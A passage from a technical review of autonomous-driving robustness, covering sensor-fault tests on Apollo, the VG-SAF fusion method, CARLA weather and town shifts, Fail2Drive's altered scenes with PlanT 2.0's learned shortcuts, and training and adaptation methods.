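| Blur | 25.0 | Rain, snow or mud on the sensor | 85.8 |
| White-balance shift | 9.4 | Signals from other cars' lidars | 78.6 |
| Ice on the lens | 2.7 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Rotated or shifted camera | 0.6 each | Lost beams | 60.8 |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Noise from internal circuits | 51.0 |

Even the mildest lidar fault caused more violations than the worst camera fault. Apollo takes the positions of obstacles directly from the lidar and uses the camera mainly to classify them, so it can correct for a tilted camera. A tilted lidar, however, puts every obstacle in the wrong place, and Apollo can't use the camera to correct the error because the camera measures distance less precisely.

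FADE searches for harmful settings, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary driving. Randomly placed mud would probably do less damage, and random settings produced fewer violations in a comparison test. The search makes FADE a little like an attack, although it only varies natural faults.

Tian and colleagues suggest that Apollo tolerates lost beams better than misalignment because lidars age slowly and the stack can adapt. Their test can't support this, since each fault was present at full strength in a short scenario. A simpler explanation is that when half the lidar points on a car are missing, the rest still show it in the right place. Even so, Apollo tolerated lost beams poorly, breaking a rule in more than half of those scenarios.

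Even a perfect lidar could not correct errors in recognizing traffic-light colors. In the white-balance tests, a reddish tint caused Apollo to classify green lights as red and stop, while a yellowish tint caused it to classify yellow lights as green and drive through.

Tian and colleagues then reproduced some of the faults on a real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes as traffic. They covered part of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved or tilted the lidar, and shone a bright torch at both sensors. They tested only cases in which the simulated car had failed. On average, the real car also failed in 60% of these cases with a covered lens, 62% with confetti, 80% with a shifted lidar, 82% with a tilted lidar and 92% with strong light. Because of this selection, the tests don't show how often the real car would fail where the simulated one drove safely.

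### VG-SAF: estimating which data to trust

A Kalman filter accounts for expected errors, but TransFuser's attention does not. VG-SAF, the fusion method proposed in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, accounts for them by using a network to predict an uncertainty V for each part of the camera image and the lidar map. The agent uses V to weaken unreliable data before they reach the planner.

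Training requires examples with known damage, so the researchers wrote a fault generator with eight camera modes and five lidar modes. It produces each corrupted image or lidar map together with a mask M that records the damage at every point, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). The severity K is the average of M, expressed as a percentage. The last column of the table shows how many times higher the predicted uncertainty was under strong versions of each fault than with clean data.

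| Fault mode | What the generator does | K in training | Rise in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: signal loss | Makes the image black, white or snowy | 100% | 37.5× |
| Camera: local noise | Adds 2–6 grainy patches | 10–40% | 5.8× |
| Camera: flare | Overexposes 1–3 spots | 10–45% | 22.8× |
| Camera: dirt | Adds 2–4 dark blobs | 5–30% | 11.8× |
| Camera: low light | Darkens the whole image | 30–65% | 7.1× |
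| Camera: motion blur | Smears the image in one direction | 23–68% | 29.1× |
| Camera: ghosting | Adds 2–3 faint, shifted copies | 15–35% | 3.6× |
| Camera: colour shift | Makes the image warmer or cooler | 1–7% | 1.1× |
| Lidar: signal loss | Fills the map with false returns | 100% | 57.9× |
| Lidar: range loss | Removes more points at greater distances | 20–55% | 6.2× |
| Lidar: blocked sector | Empties a wedge of the map | 8–25% | 37.7× |
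| Lidar: dust | Adds clusters of false returns | 5–20% | 3.2× |
| Lidar: measurement noise | Alters the values in occupied cells | 20–60% | 5.7× |

During training, the network processes a clean and a corrupted version of the same scene. The target for the uncertainty of the corrupted version is

V(target) = V(clean) × exp(αM)

With α = 3, the value used for most outputs, half-damaged data should have 4.5 times the uncertainty of clean data, and destroyed data should have 20 times. Vehicle detection in the lidar map uses α = 4.6, which raises the factor for destroyed data to about 100. The training also reduces the penalty for wrong answers where the input is damaged, so the network doesn't have to guess what is behind mud.

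VG-SAF then reduces the uncertainty maps to the same coarse grids as TransFuser's, keeping the worst value in each cell, and computes two weights. The local gate weakens single cells:

gate = exp(−ηV)

The strength η is learned. With η = 0.3, for example, a clean cell with V = 1 keeps 74% of its strength and a muddy one with V = 12 keeps 3%.

The trust weight compares the sensors as a whole. It uses the lower quartile s of each sensor's uncertainties, the value below which a quarter of its cells lie:

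t(lidar) = exp(−κ₁s(lidar)) / [exp(−κ₁s(lidar)) + exp(−κ₂s(camera))]

The camera's trust is 1 − t(lidar), and κ₁ and κ₂ are also learned. If mud covers half the image, more than a quarter of the cells may still be clean. In that case, the camera's trust does not drop, and the local gate handles the muddy cells. If the whole lidar map is bad, s(lidar) rises and the lidar's trust falls. With both κ at 0.1, a lidar quartile of 30 and a camera quartile of 1, it falls to 0.05. VG-SAF converts each t into 0.15 + 0.7t, which stays between 0.15 and 0.85, so neither sensor is ever completely ignored. It then multiplies each cell's features by the local gate and the trust weight.

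A separate output estimates the uncertainty U of the planned path. If the forward and sideways errors sum to e, the training loss is e/U + 2 log U, which is smallest when U = e/2. U should therefore be larger when larger errors are likely. A high U could serve as an alarm, but the researchers did not connect it to a controller that slows or stops the car.

In tests, the weights changed much more in response to lidar faults than to camera faults. As lidar damage rose from 0 to 90%, the average weight on lidar features fell from 0.25 to 0.01. The same damage to the camera lowered its weight only from 0.50 to 0.38, still above the intact lidar's 0.34. When both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight rose. Average weights are an imperfect measure of influence because the features differ in size, but the researchers acknowledge that the two uncertainty scales don't match well.

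They also list two limitations. The agent hardly reacts to colour shifts, which may be a problem because Apollo makes errors at tinted traffic lights. When a signal is lost completely, the local gate can't find any reliable cells, so they recommend a separate sensor-health check or a fallback.

### Results on Longest6

The researchers compared VG-SAF with four agents that they built from the same kinds of network: TransFuser, an equal-weight agent that corresponds to late fusion, and two agents with a single sensor. For each of the 36 routes, they drew one camera fault and one lidar fault from the generator and applied the camera fault, the lidar fault or both to every frame. The driving scores are averages of three runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

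| Agent | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor only | 18.4 ± 6.1 | 16.8 ± 6.5 | – |
| Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

With a corrupted camera, VG-SAF completed 91.2% of the route distance and had an infraction score of 0.51, compared with 84.6% and 0.40 for TransFuser. Most of its advantage therefore came from fewer or less serious infractions. In one low-light replay, TransFuser mistook the gravel beside a bend for road and drove onto it, while VG-SAF stayed on the road.

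VG-SAF takes 34 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 34 centimetres in that time, so the extra computation need not cause a serious delay.

### How firm is the 10.5-point gain?

With the camera corrupted, VG-SAF scored 10.5 points more than TransFuser. For three runs each, the standard error of this difference is

√(7.3²/3 + 5.9²/3) = 5.4 points

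Three runs give only a rough idea of the true spread, so the 95% interval is wider than the usual two standard errors. The multiplier is about 2.78, and the margin is 15 points:

| Corrupted | Gain over TransFuser | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 10.5 | −4.5 to 25.5 |
| Lidar | 8.5 | −5.4 to 22.4 |
| Both | 13.7 | −1.2 to 28.6 |
| Average of the three | 10.9 | 4.3 to 17.5 |

None of the three gains is reliable on its own, but their average is reliable if the results under the three conditions are independent. They may not be, since the same trained agents probably drove in all three. Repeated drives also don't show how much the scores would change if the researchers trained each agent again. The researchers would need about 14 runs per agent and condition to measure a 10.5-point gain with a margin of 5 points.

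TransFuser's lead over equal-weight fusion is better supported. It is 17.4 points with a corrupted camera, and Chitta and colleagues found a 25-point gap with clean sensors. Smaller differences in the table mean little. The researchers explain why TransFuser lost more from camera faults than from lidar faults, but its scores under the two kinds of fault differ by only 4.3 points, less than their standard error.

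The table has no row for clean sensors, so it shows which agent drove best with faults, but not how much the faults lowered each agent's score or whether VG-SAF's gates make it drive worse when nothing is wrong. TransFuser's 2022 score of 47.3 with clean sensors is a rough substitute. Compared with that score, TransFuser scored 32% lower with a corrupted camera, 23% lower with a corrupted lidar and 48% lower with both. But the 2022 agent had three cameras instead of one and was trained on different data, so these percentages could be well off.

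The choice of faults may also favour VG-SAF, because the test faults come from the same generator used to train it. As a precaution, the researchers tested it with new random seeds, as well as the new routes and stronger faults mentioned earlier. A blocked lidar sector, for instance, reached an average severity of 64%, although the training range ended at 25%. They also tried random and elliptical masks that match none of the 13 modes. With both sensors about half covered by such masks, the typical error of the planned path was 0.3 metres, compared with 1.3 metres when they switched both weights off.

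These precautions address the concern that VG-SAF memorised particular images, but they don't show that it can handle a kind of fault missing from the generator. The VG-SAF paper acknowledges that this evidence still has to come from real vehicles. The test with the weights switched off also put the path-planning network at a disadvantage, because the network had learned to work with weakened features and wasn't retrained without the weights. Another limitation is that path error is an open-loop measure.

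It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights and how much from training on corrupted data. All the agents used the same training data, but the researchers don't state whether TransFuser also trained on corrupted versions of it. If TransFuser trained only on clean data, that may explain some of its deficit, since training on corrupted data can make an agent more robust without a new fusion method. Training TransFuser with the same generator would show how much each contributes.

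The researchers did not rerun other robust fusion methods either, such as CrossFuser, MaskFuser, PolicyFuser and CAFuser. They argue that a fair comparison would require matching each method's training, perception outputs and test interface. That is a reasonable defence of a controlled comparison within one family of agents, but it leaves open whether VG-SAF is better than these other methods.

### When a second sensor helps, and when it does harm

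A second sensor helps most when it supplies the information the damaged one has lost. With a corrupted camera, TransFuser scored 32.1 and the camera-only agent 18.4, so the working lidar probably helped. An intact lidar can still locate parked cars, but it can't detect whether a traffic light is red.

A second sensor can do harm when it is the one that fails, so the fair comparison is with an agent that never had it. The 2022 camera-only agent scored 37.3 with a clean camera, about the same as TransFuser's 36.4 with a clean camera and a corrupted lidar. The corrupted lidar seems to have cancelled the benefit of having a lidar, without making TransFuser worse than a camera-only agent. Equal-weight fusion scored 16.2, which is 21 points below the camera-only agent, but most of that gap already existed with healthy sensors and so comes more from the design than from the fault. VG-SAF's 44.9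 suggests that a partly damaged lidar can still help an agent that can detect and ignore the damaged parts, although the comparison spans two studies and the margin is within their noise.

Training can also prepare a network to lose a sensor entirely. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a 3D object detector trained with a sensor randomly withheld 15% of the time. The detector kept 87.9% of its overall detection score without the camera and 79.7% without the lidar. However, it kept only 67.3% of its average precision without the lidar, and detection scores don't measure how well a car would drive. A working second sensor also doesn't help if the agent fails to act on its data. TransFuser++, for example, has hit obstacles that were visible in its lidar data.

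A second sensor helps least when the same cause affects both. In the Apollo tests, strong light that blinded the camera and the lidar together greatly increased the number of violations. If each sensor fails on one drive in a hundred and the failures are independent, both fail on one drive in ten thousand. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, such as low sun or freezing rain, both fail on about one drive in a thousand.

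## How do agents cope with weather and scenes unlike their training?

An agent with working sensors can still fail if the weather, the town or the objects on the road differ from those in its training data. CARLA researchers first tested this by changing the weather and the town. Fail2Drive, the most detailed recent benchmark, keeps the place and traffic fixed and changes only selected objects, such as the warning sign at a construction site.

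### New weather and new towns in the early benchmarks

*CARLA*, the 2017 paper that introduced the simulator, compared a modular stack with two end-to-end agents. One learned by imitating about 14 hours of human driving, and the other by trial and error (reinforcement learning) for the equivalent of 12 days. The training conditions were Town 1 on a clear day, at a clear sunset, in daytime rain and just after rain. The new weather was a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset, and the new town was Town 2.

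In the hardest task, the agent had to reach a destination among cars and pedestrians within a time limit. Collisions did not end the drive. These are the success rates:

| Test conditions | Modular stack | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 77% | 83% | 7% |
| New weather | 89% | 82% | 2% |
| New town | 24% | 38% | 2% |
| New town and new weather | 44% | 42% | 4% |

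The new town cut the success rates of the two better systems by more than half, while new weather made no clear difference. The paper specifies 25 drives per condition, which gives a margin of error of 20 to 25 points for a difference between conditions. The losses of 53 and 45 points in the new town are too large to be chance, though the modular stack's gain in new weather could be. The distances between collisions with other cars show the same pattern. The imitation agent drove 3.3 kilometres between them in training conditions, 1.9 in new weather and 0.6 in the new town.

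Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest this happened because the agents had trained in four kinds of weather but only one town. The result therefore shows only that varied training can prepare an agent for similar weather, not that weather is harmless.

The modular stack tended to succeed or fail completely, because its hand-written planner drove well when perception found the road but had nothing to follow otherwise. On straight trips in the new town and new weather, the stack succeeded half the time and the imitation agent 80%.

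*Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) describes two later agents that completed every drive of this test in both towns. But Town 2 is an easy test of how agents handle a new place. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) describes it as a smaller version of Town 1 with different textures, and Town 1 has only one-lane roads and T-junctions.

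Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a stricter benchmark called NoCrash. It kept the two towns and the split between four training weathers and two new ones, but any collision above a fixed strength ended the drive as a failure. It also had three levels of traffic. Their own agent, CILRS, used one camera and the car's speed:

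| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and new weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

Dense traffic lowered CILRS's success rate by 55 points even in its training conditions. A new town and weather lowered it by only 7 points on empty roads but by 27 in regular traffic. An agent that can follow its lane in an unfamiliar town may still be worse at reacting to cars there.

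This table doesn't separate the effect of weather from that of town. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives NoCrash results for another agent in new weather alone, which had little effect, as in 2017. The agent's success rate went from 98% to 90% without traffic, from 90% to 88% in regular traffic, and from 50% to 52% in dense traffic.

More training data did not solve the problem. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, all from one town, and 10 hours gave the best results in most tests. With more data, the agent was more likely to stop and never set off again. In the recordings, a stationary car usually remains stationary a moment later, so a network can learn that low speed means no throttle. Codevilla and colleagues also noticed that CILRS reacted better to car models and colours that were common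 in its training data, so it had apparently learned to brake for particular cars as well as for cars in general.

### Fog, storms and darkness in recent tests

Newer agents have driven in worse weather. *WZPlanner* compares driving scores in work zones with closed lanes, merges and detours. It replays the same scenes in three kinds of weather, with 211 routes in all. BF++ is an agent trained specifically for work zones.

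| Agent | Clear day | Fog | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF++, camera and lidar | 68.0 | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| BF++, camera only | 65.8 | 64.1 | 59.0 |
| SimLingo | 60.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 |
| TransFuser++ | 25.2 | 26.5 | 26.4 |

SimLingo scored about 2 points lower in the storm than on a clear day. Its clear-day score of 60 is 25 points below its Bench2Drive score, so the work zones probably lowered its score far more than the weather did, although the routes also differ in other ways. TransFuser++ completed only 1.5% of the routes successfully, so bad weather could not lower its success rate much. With about 70 routes in each kind of weather, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

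The test probably understates the danger of a real storm, because CARLA's rain does not affect lidar data or tyre grip. Both versions of BF++ also use a separate lidar to control their speed, so the simulated storm could not prevent the speed control from detecting an obstacle.

A change of town affected BF++ much more. Its developers trained it on data from Towns 1 and 10 and tested it on recordings from Towns 2 to 5. The average error of its planned path rose from 8 to about 60 centimetres. Its F1 score for work-zone boundaries, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and false detections, fell from about 0.72 to 0.17. Adding lidar data did not help. These are open-loop results, so they don't show how many extra crashes the errors would cause.

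Weather can matter more when it hides the road. In *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026), a CILRS agent that relied on an ordinary camera completed 52% of its routes in heavy fog and 55% in night-time glare. Both success rates were only about 4 points lower in a town it had never seen, so the unfamiliar town was clearly not its main problem. CILRS is an old agent, and its 97% success rate on NoCrash's empty roads came from a different test, so the exact effect of the fog is uncertain.

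Darkness can also be a large shift for an agent trained only by day. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tested this in VISTA, another driving simulator. Moving from day to night lowered performance by about 31%, as much as moving from rural to urban roads, while light rain lowered it by about 7%. Changing both place and time of day could reduce performance by less than the sum of the two separate losses, while changing both season and time of day often reduced it by more. A benchmark that changes one condition at a time may therefore give a poor estimate of performance when several change at once.

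The clearest recent evidence on new towns in CARLA comes from PlanT 2.0, a privileged agent that receives object positions and a simple map instead of camera images. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained one version with data from Town 13 and one without, then tested both on CARLA's long validation routes in that town. The version trained without Town 13 data scored 13.4 points, compared with 28.6 for the other. These are normalised driving scores, which don't penalise an agent for the extra infractions that come from driving further.

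PlanT 2.0 doesn't see buildings or lighting, so unfamiliar ones can't explain why it performed worse without training on Town 13. Either the town's road layouts and traffic situations mattered, or the training data had become too uniform. Town 13 made up almost 40% of the original data, and the researchers replaced it with repeated examples from the other towns. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

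### Fail2Drive: the same road with one change

Most CARLA benchmarks hardly test how agents handle unfamiliar objects in a familiar town, because agents train on the same types of scene they later drive in. Gerstenecker and colleagues created Fail2Drive in April 2026 to test this. It has 100 pairs of routes in Town 13, with an average route length of 219 metres. Each pair consists of an ordinary CARLA scene and a version with the same road, traffic and destination but one deliberate change. The rules forbid training on the altered scenes.

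The changes belong to 17 new classes in four categories:

- Irrelevant objects, which the agent should ignore, such as a construction site in the opposite lane, a crowd on the pavement or a picture of a child on a bus stop.
- Unfamiliar obstacles that the agent has to steer around, such as a car parked at an odd angle or a construction site with missing parts.
- Unfamiliar reasons to brake, such as a crossing animal, a partly covered stop sign or a car ahead whose brake lights don't work.
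- Situations that call for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following pedestrians who are walking in the lane.

Seven learned agents drove all the routes with three seeds. Their success rates fell by an average of 22.8%, or 15 percentage points:

| Agent | Familiar scene | Altered scene | Loss in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (privileged) | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
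| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |

The researchers also extended PDM-Lite, the rule-based privileged agent, to handle the new scenes. It then succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the altered ones, so almost all the altered scenes are solvable, at least by a program designed for them.

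TransFuser++'s loss of 17 points is convincing, because the margin of error would be about 12 points even if the routes were not paired. Orion's loss of 6 points could depend on the choice of routes. Orion and SimLingo both use language models, but Orion had the smallest relative drop and SimLingo one of the largest, so general knowledge from language and images evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to new scenes.

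The average also hides large differences between the four categories. For each category, Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) in a harmonic mean:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

TransFuser++, for example, has a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1% on the altered routes, which gives an HM of 67.5. If an agent never completes a scene successfully, its HM is zero, however far it drives. The next table shows the relative change in HM for the four agents that drove the familiar routes well:

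| What the altered scene requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an irrelevant object | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% |
| Braking for an unfamiliar reason | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% |

### The wall, the missing sign and the ignored obstacles

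In the most extreme scene, a wall blocks the whole road, and the agent has to stop and wait 60 seconds for it to disappear. In four out of five cases, the wall has a large picture of a road on it. The four agents scored close to 100 on the familiar version of the scene and zero on the altered one. SimLingo steered along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it.

The agents also failed in the fifth case, which has no picture of a road, so the picture can't be the whole explanation. TransFuser++ also has a lidar, which measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it. The sensor data therefore included the information needed to stop, but the agent had not learned to stop for a flat surface across the road.

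In CARLA's standard construction-site scene, a large warning sign stands in front of a row of cones, and the agent has to change lanes. Without the sign, TransFuser++'s HM fell from 33 to zero and SimLingo's from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on the standard scene but zero without the cones, even though the sign was still in its lane and the simulator gave it the sign's exact position.

Training data can produce this behaviour even when the training method is sound. Suppose an agent sees 1,000 examples of a driver steering around a construction site, all with cones. The rule "change lanes when there are cones" fits these examples as well as "change lanes when something blocks the lane". The two rules differ only when a blocked lane has no cones or when cones stand somewhere harmless.

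Fail2Drive tests both cases. PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre around a construction site that was not in its lane. It did the same for a mailbox on the centre line, perhaps because a small object in that position resembles a cone. SimLingo slowed down and prepared to change lanes near irrelevant construction sites, but usually drove on.

Gerstenecker and colleagues suspect that TransFuser++ had learned the pattern of lidar points that a standard construction site produces. SimLingo has no lidar and coped better without the sign, which fits this explanation, but the two agents differ in many other ways. The exact scores may also be unreliable because the 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, or about six per class, and a single variation such as the missing sign may appear in just one or two pairs.

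All four agents did badly when other unfamiliar objects blocked the lane. TransFuser++ had the highest HM, at 23, and the other three scored about 12. In one example, the obstacle is clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the agent doesn't mark it as an object and drives into it. Many of these obstacles came from the same source as CARLA's standard objects, so their graphic style is unlikely to explain the failures.

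### Planning errors with correct information

Some of these failures occur even when perception is accurate. On a road completely blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales, PlanT 2.0's HM fell by 69.5%, although it received the true positions of objects. In another example from the same class, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

PlanT 2.0's perfect information has limits, however. The only static objects in its training data came from construction scenes, so other obstacles may have been unfamiliar even with correct coordinates. Its input also excluded pedestrians who were standing still. If this filter was also used in Fail2Drive, pedestrians walking in the lane would have disappeared from the input whenever they paused. The blocked roads and missing cones are better evidence of planning errors, because its training included vehicles and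 construction signs.

In their PlanT 2.0 paper, Gerstenecker and colleagues looked for the causes of such errors by changing one input at a time and observing the planned path and speed. They found several shortcuts:

| Change to the input | What PlanT 2.0 planned | Likely cause in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| The car starts much closer to an obstacle | Its usual lane change, too gradual to miss the obstacle | PDM-Lite always changes lanes in nearly the same way |
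| The car is already turned 10 to 15 degrees towards the other lane, with traffic approaching | To drive on at normal speed | PDM-Lite turns out only when the road is clear |
| The car is less than 6 metres from a parked car that is about to pull out | To drive at 36 km/h and hit it | The parked car normally pulls out earlier |
| The speed limit is higher, with a pedestrian ahead | To stop closer to the pedestrian | Higher limits usually mean higher speeds and longer braking distances |

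The shortcut in the second row could be especially dangerous in traffic. PlanT 2.0 tends to treat the angle of its own car as a sign that the road is clear, so once it starts to overtake, it may not pull back for an oncoming car as a human driver could. It learned only from successful drives, in which PDM-Lite had always checked the road before turning out. Those drives also had no examples of what to do after a crash, and PlanT 2.0 often kept accelerating after one.

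TransFuser++ and SimLingo also learned from PDM-Lite, so they may have some of the same shortcuts. These tests covered only PlanT 2.0, because moving an object in a list is much easier than moving it consistently in a camera image and a point cloud. Fail2Drive confirms in closed loop that PlanT 2.0 depends on cones and that the other agents depend on familiar cues of their own.

### Animals, covered signs and irrelevant objects

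The agents were better at braking for unfamiliar road users than at steering around unfamiliar obstacles. Fail2Drive replaces crossing pedestrians with 17 kinds of animal. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs look a little like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD placed its "pedestrian" box around an animal's legs. This generalisation is useful, but it depends on shape, so a child crawling on the road might be harder to recognise than a deer.

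Covering or damaging stop signs had no effect on three of the four agents. One of them, PlanT 2.0, doesn't need to see the signs because the simulator gives it the stopping line directly. The other two, HiP-AD and TransFuser++, recognised the altered signs. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of the scenes. It still noticed the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

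SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car, instead of an emergency vehicle, took their right of way. They seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles do this, whereas a careful driver would brake for any car on a collision course.

The agents were best at ignoring irrelevant objects, although SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% more slowly near them. Good results in this category don't necessarily mean that an agent can distinguish relevant objects from irrelevant ones, because an agent that ignores everything unfamiliar will drive correctly past a strange object on the pavement but hit the same object in its lane. TransFuser++ did very well in this category and badly with unfamiliar obstacles, which is consistent with ignoring everything unfamiliar.

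To test the effect of an object's identity more directly, Bulat and colleagues placed 14 objects, including a trampoline, a doghouse, a vending machine and a plastic chair, half a metre into the lane, with about 8 metres of free road beside them. TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD passed every object in all three runs. TFv6 did not pass the vending machine in two of three runs, and the same was true of the plastic chair, but it passed the other 12 objects every time. Four such cases in 42 runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that an agent's decision can depend on what an object is as well as on how much room it leaves.

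### Memorised scenes or contrived tests?

Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on recurring patterns in CARLA and have not learned general concepts such as free and occupied space. The strongest support comes from the construction sites. Removing a sign or some cones leaves the same lane blocked, so an agent that had learned to avoid obstacles should still change lanes.

One objection is that some of the scenes are contrived. Few drivers will ever meet a crocodile or a wall with a road painted on it, and real obstacles don't vanish after exactly 60 seconds. The researchers chose unlikely scenes partly because agents built on large pretrained networks may already have seen more common ones.

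A rough calculation suggests that the walls only slightly affect the overall result. If they account for five of the 100 pairs, and TransFuser++ completed all five familiar versions and none of the altered ones, then without them its success rate would fall from 77.4% to 64.3%, a relative drop of 17% instead of 22%. SimLingo's would fall from 78.2% to 57.9%, a drop of 26% instead of 31%. Most of the loss therefore comes from other scenes, many of them ordinary, such as badly parked cars, pedestrians walking on roads without pavements, and roadworks where workers forgot the signs.

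A more serious objection is that the category with the largest losses may reflect missing training examples rather than memorisation. CARLA's training scenes contain obstacles that a car can pass, but none that require it to stop and wait for the road to clear, so an agent that fails to wait may never have learned to. The remedy would then be to add examples of waiting. SimLingo's performance behind pedestrians on the road looks more like memorisation. It collided in 87% of those runs, and its commentary often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist, as if it had mistaken the pedestrians for something from its training.

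Some failures also have little to do with unfamiliar scenes. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports that accidents, construction sites and yielding to emergency vehicles remain difficult for most planners even on Bench2Drive's standard routes. TransFuser++'s HM was only 33 with the construction sign still in place. Orion did better with the altered obstacles, and its HM for steering around them rose from about 23 to 34. That could be chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that every agent depends on the standard layout.

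The experiments by Bulat and colleagues also count against the broadest version of the claim. At gaps between parked cars classed as too narrow to pass, TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs and HiP-AD in 11. In 25 of 36 runs, TransFuser++ also stopped rather than pass a vending machine that stuck out into its lane. It can evidently respond to some unfamiliar obstructions, even though it drives into others. Of the two agents that have since taken the top places on Fail2Drive, TFv6 stopped at the same narrow gaps every time and BridgeDrive never did.

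The evidence suggests that the agents have learned some cues that work beyond their training scenes, such as an upright figure crossing the road, and others that work only in CARLA's standard layouts, so they have not purely memorised those scenes. A high score on familiar routes does not show which kind of cue an agent uses. For example, PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the seven agents on the familiar routes but the largest drop on the altered ones.

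## Which methods make an agent more robust?

Researchers have tried four ways to make an agent more robust: training it on damaged data, adapting its network during the drive, screening out bad sensor data, and adding a second program that checks its plans. Programs that check plans have produced large gains in CARLA, but the studies tested them only in unfamiliar scenes with intact sensors.

### Training on damaged data

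Corruption training changes the training data and nothing else:

1. A script takes a recorded frame and the path that the expert drove.
2. It applies a random corruption to the frame and leaves the path unchanged.
3. The network predicts a path from the damaged frame, and training adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to the expert's path.

The network should come to rely on features that survive the damage, such as the outline of a car. The method adds no computing time during the drive.

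Training on very strong corruptions can teach an agent to keep driving when it cannot see and should stop, unless the data also include examples of stopping. The recorded expert could see and kept going, and the network has to imitate that driving even when a corruption hides the whole scene. The prediction with the smallest average error is then roughly the average recorded path, which leads more or less straight ahead at normal speed.

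Sensor dropout blanks whole sensors during training. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used it in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* to train DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and practises driving within those predictions. At each training step, they draw a random whole number from 0 to n − 1, where n is the number of sensors, and blank that many sensors at random. With seven sensors, an average of three are blank, and the agent has all seven in one step out of seven on average.

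Dropout slowed early training, but the final scores matched or slightly exceeded those of ordinary training in three CARLA tasks and three tasks in another simulator. Dropout therefore seems to do little harm to performance on clean runs. The study reports these scores only in charts, where a loss of a few percent would be easy to miss.

Dropout prepares an agent for a missing sensor, whose blanked input always looks the same. But a faulty sensor may keep sending data. For example, a camera blinded by glare sends bright pixels that the agent may treat as real. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested Random Masked Encoder, an earlier dropout method that cannot select which sensor to switch off. Its scores varied less than an ordinary agent's, but it remained sensitive to glare and delayed data. Another agent, trained on images with Gaussian noise, coped better with moderate noise but got noticeably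 worse as more sensors failed.

Zollicoffer and colleagues provide the clearest numbers on how a fault detector handles unfamiliar faults. They trained an image classifier on 200,000 images, with and without Gaussian noise, to decide which frames their agent should ignore, then corrupted 75% of the frames on a four-lane road in CARLA. The agent's average reward was 572 with Gaussian noise and 484 with parts of the image blocked, but −188 with colour fringes, −466 with random changes in brightness and contrast, and −578 with glare. With a rejection rule that had no training on faults, the reward under glare was 100, so glare alone doesn't explain the classifier's low result.

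Training on one fault may therefore help with some other faults but have no effect on the rest, or even make the agent less robust to them. The strength of the fault also matters. Ceccarelli and Secci's agent had trained with blur and noise, yet both were among the faults that harmed its driving most in the test.

### Adapting the network during the drive

No training set covers every fault, so some methods let the network adjust itself to the images it receives. These images have no labels, so the method needs another sign of whether an adjustment helped. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* introduces a method called P²-TTA, which uses the network's confidence and the car's own movement:

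loss = H + λ × (distance between predicted and measured position)²

H is the average entropy of the detection outputs. For an output with probability q, the entropy is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5. The weight λ is normally 1. At each frame, the method works as follows:

1. It runs the planner again on the previous frame and compares the position predicted for the present with the position the car has actually reached.
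2. It calculates the loss and adjusts the scale and offset values in selected normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal signals within a usual range. In UniAD, these are about 30,000 of 132 million parameters.
3. It keeps each adjusted value within 0.005 of a moving average of its earlier values.
4. It runs the previous frame once more and undoes the adjustment unless the position error has shrunk.

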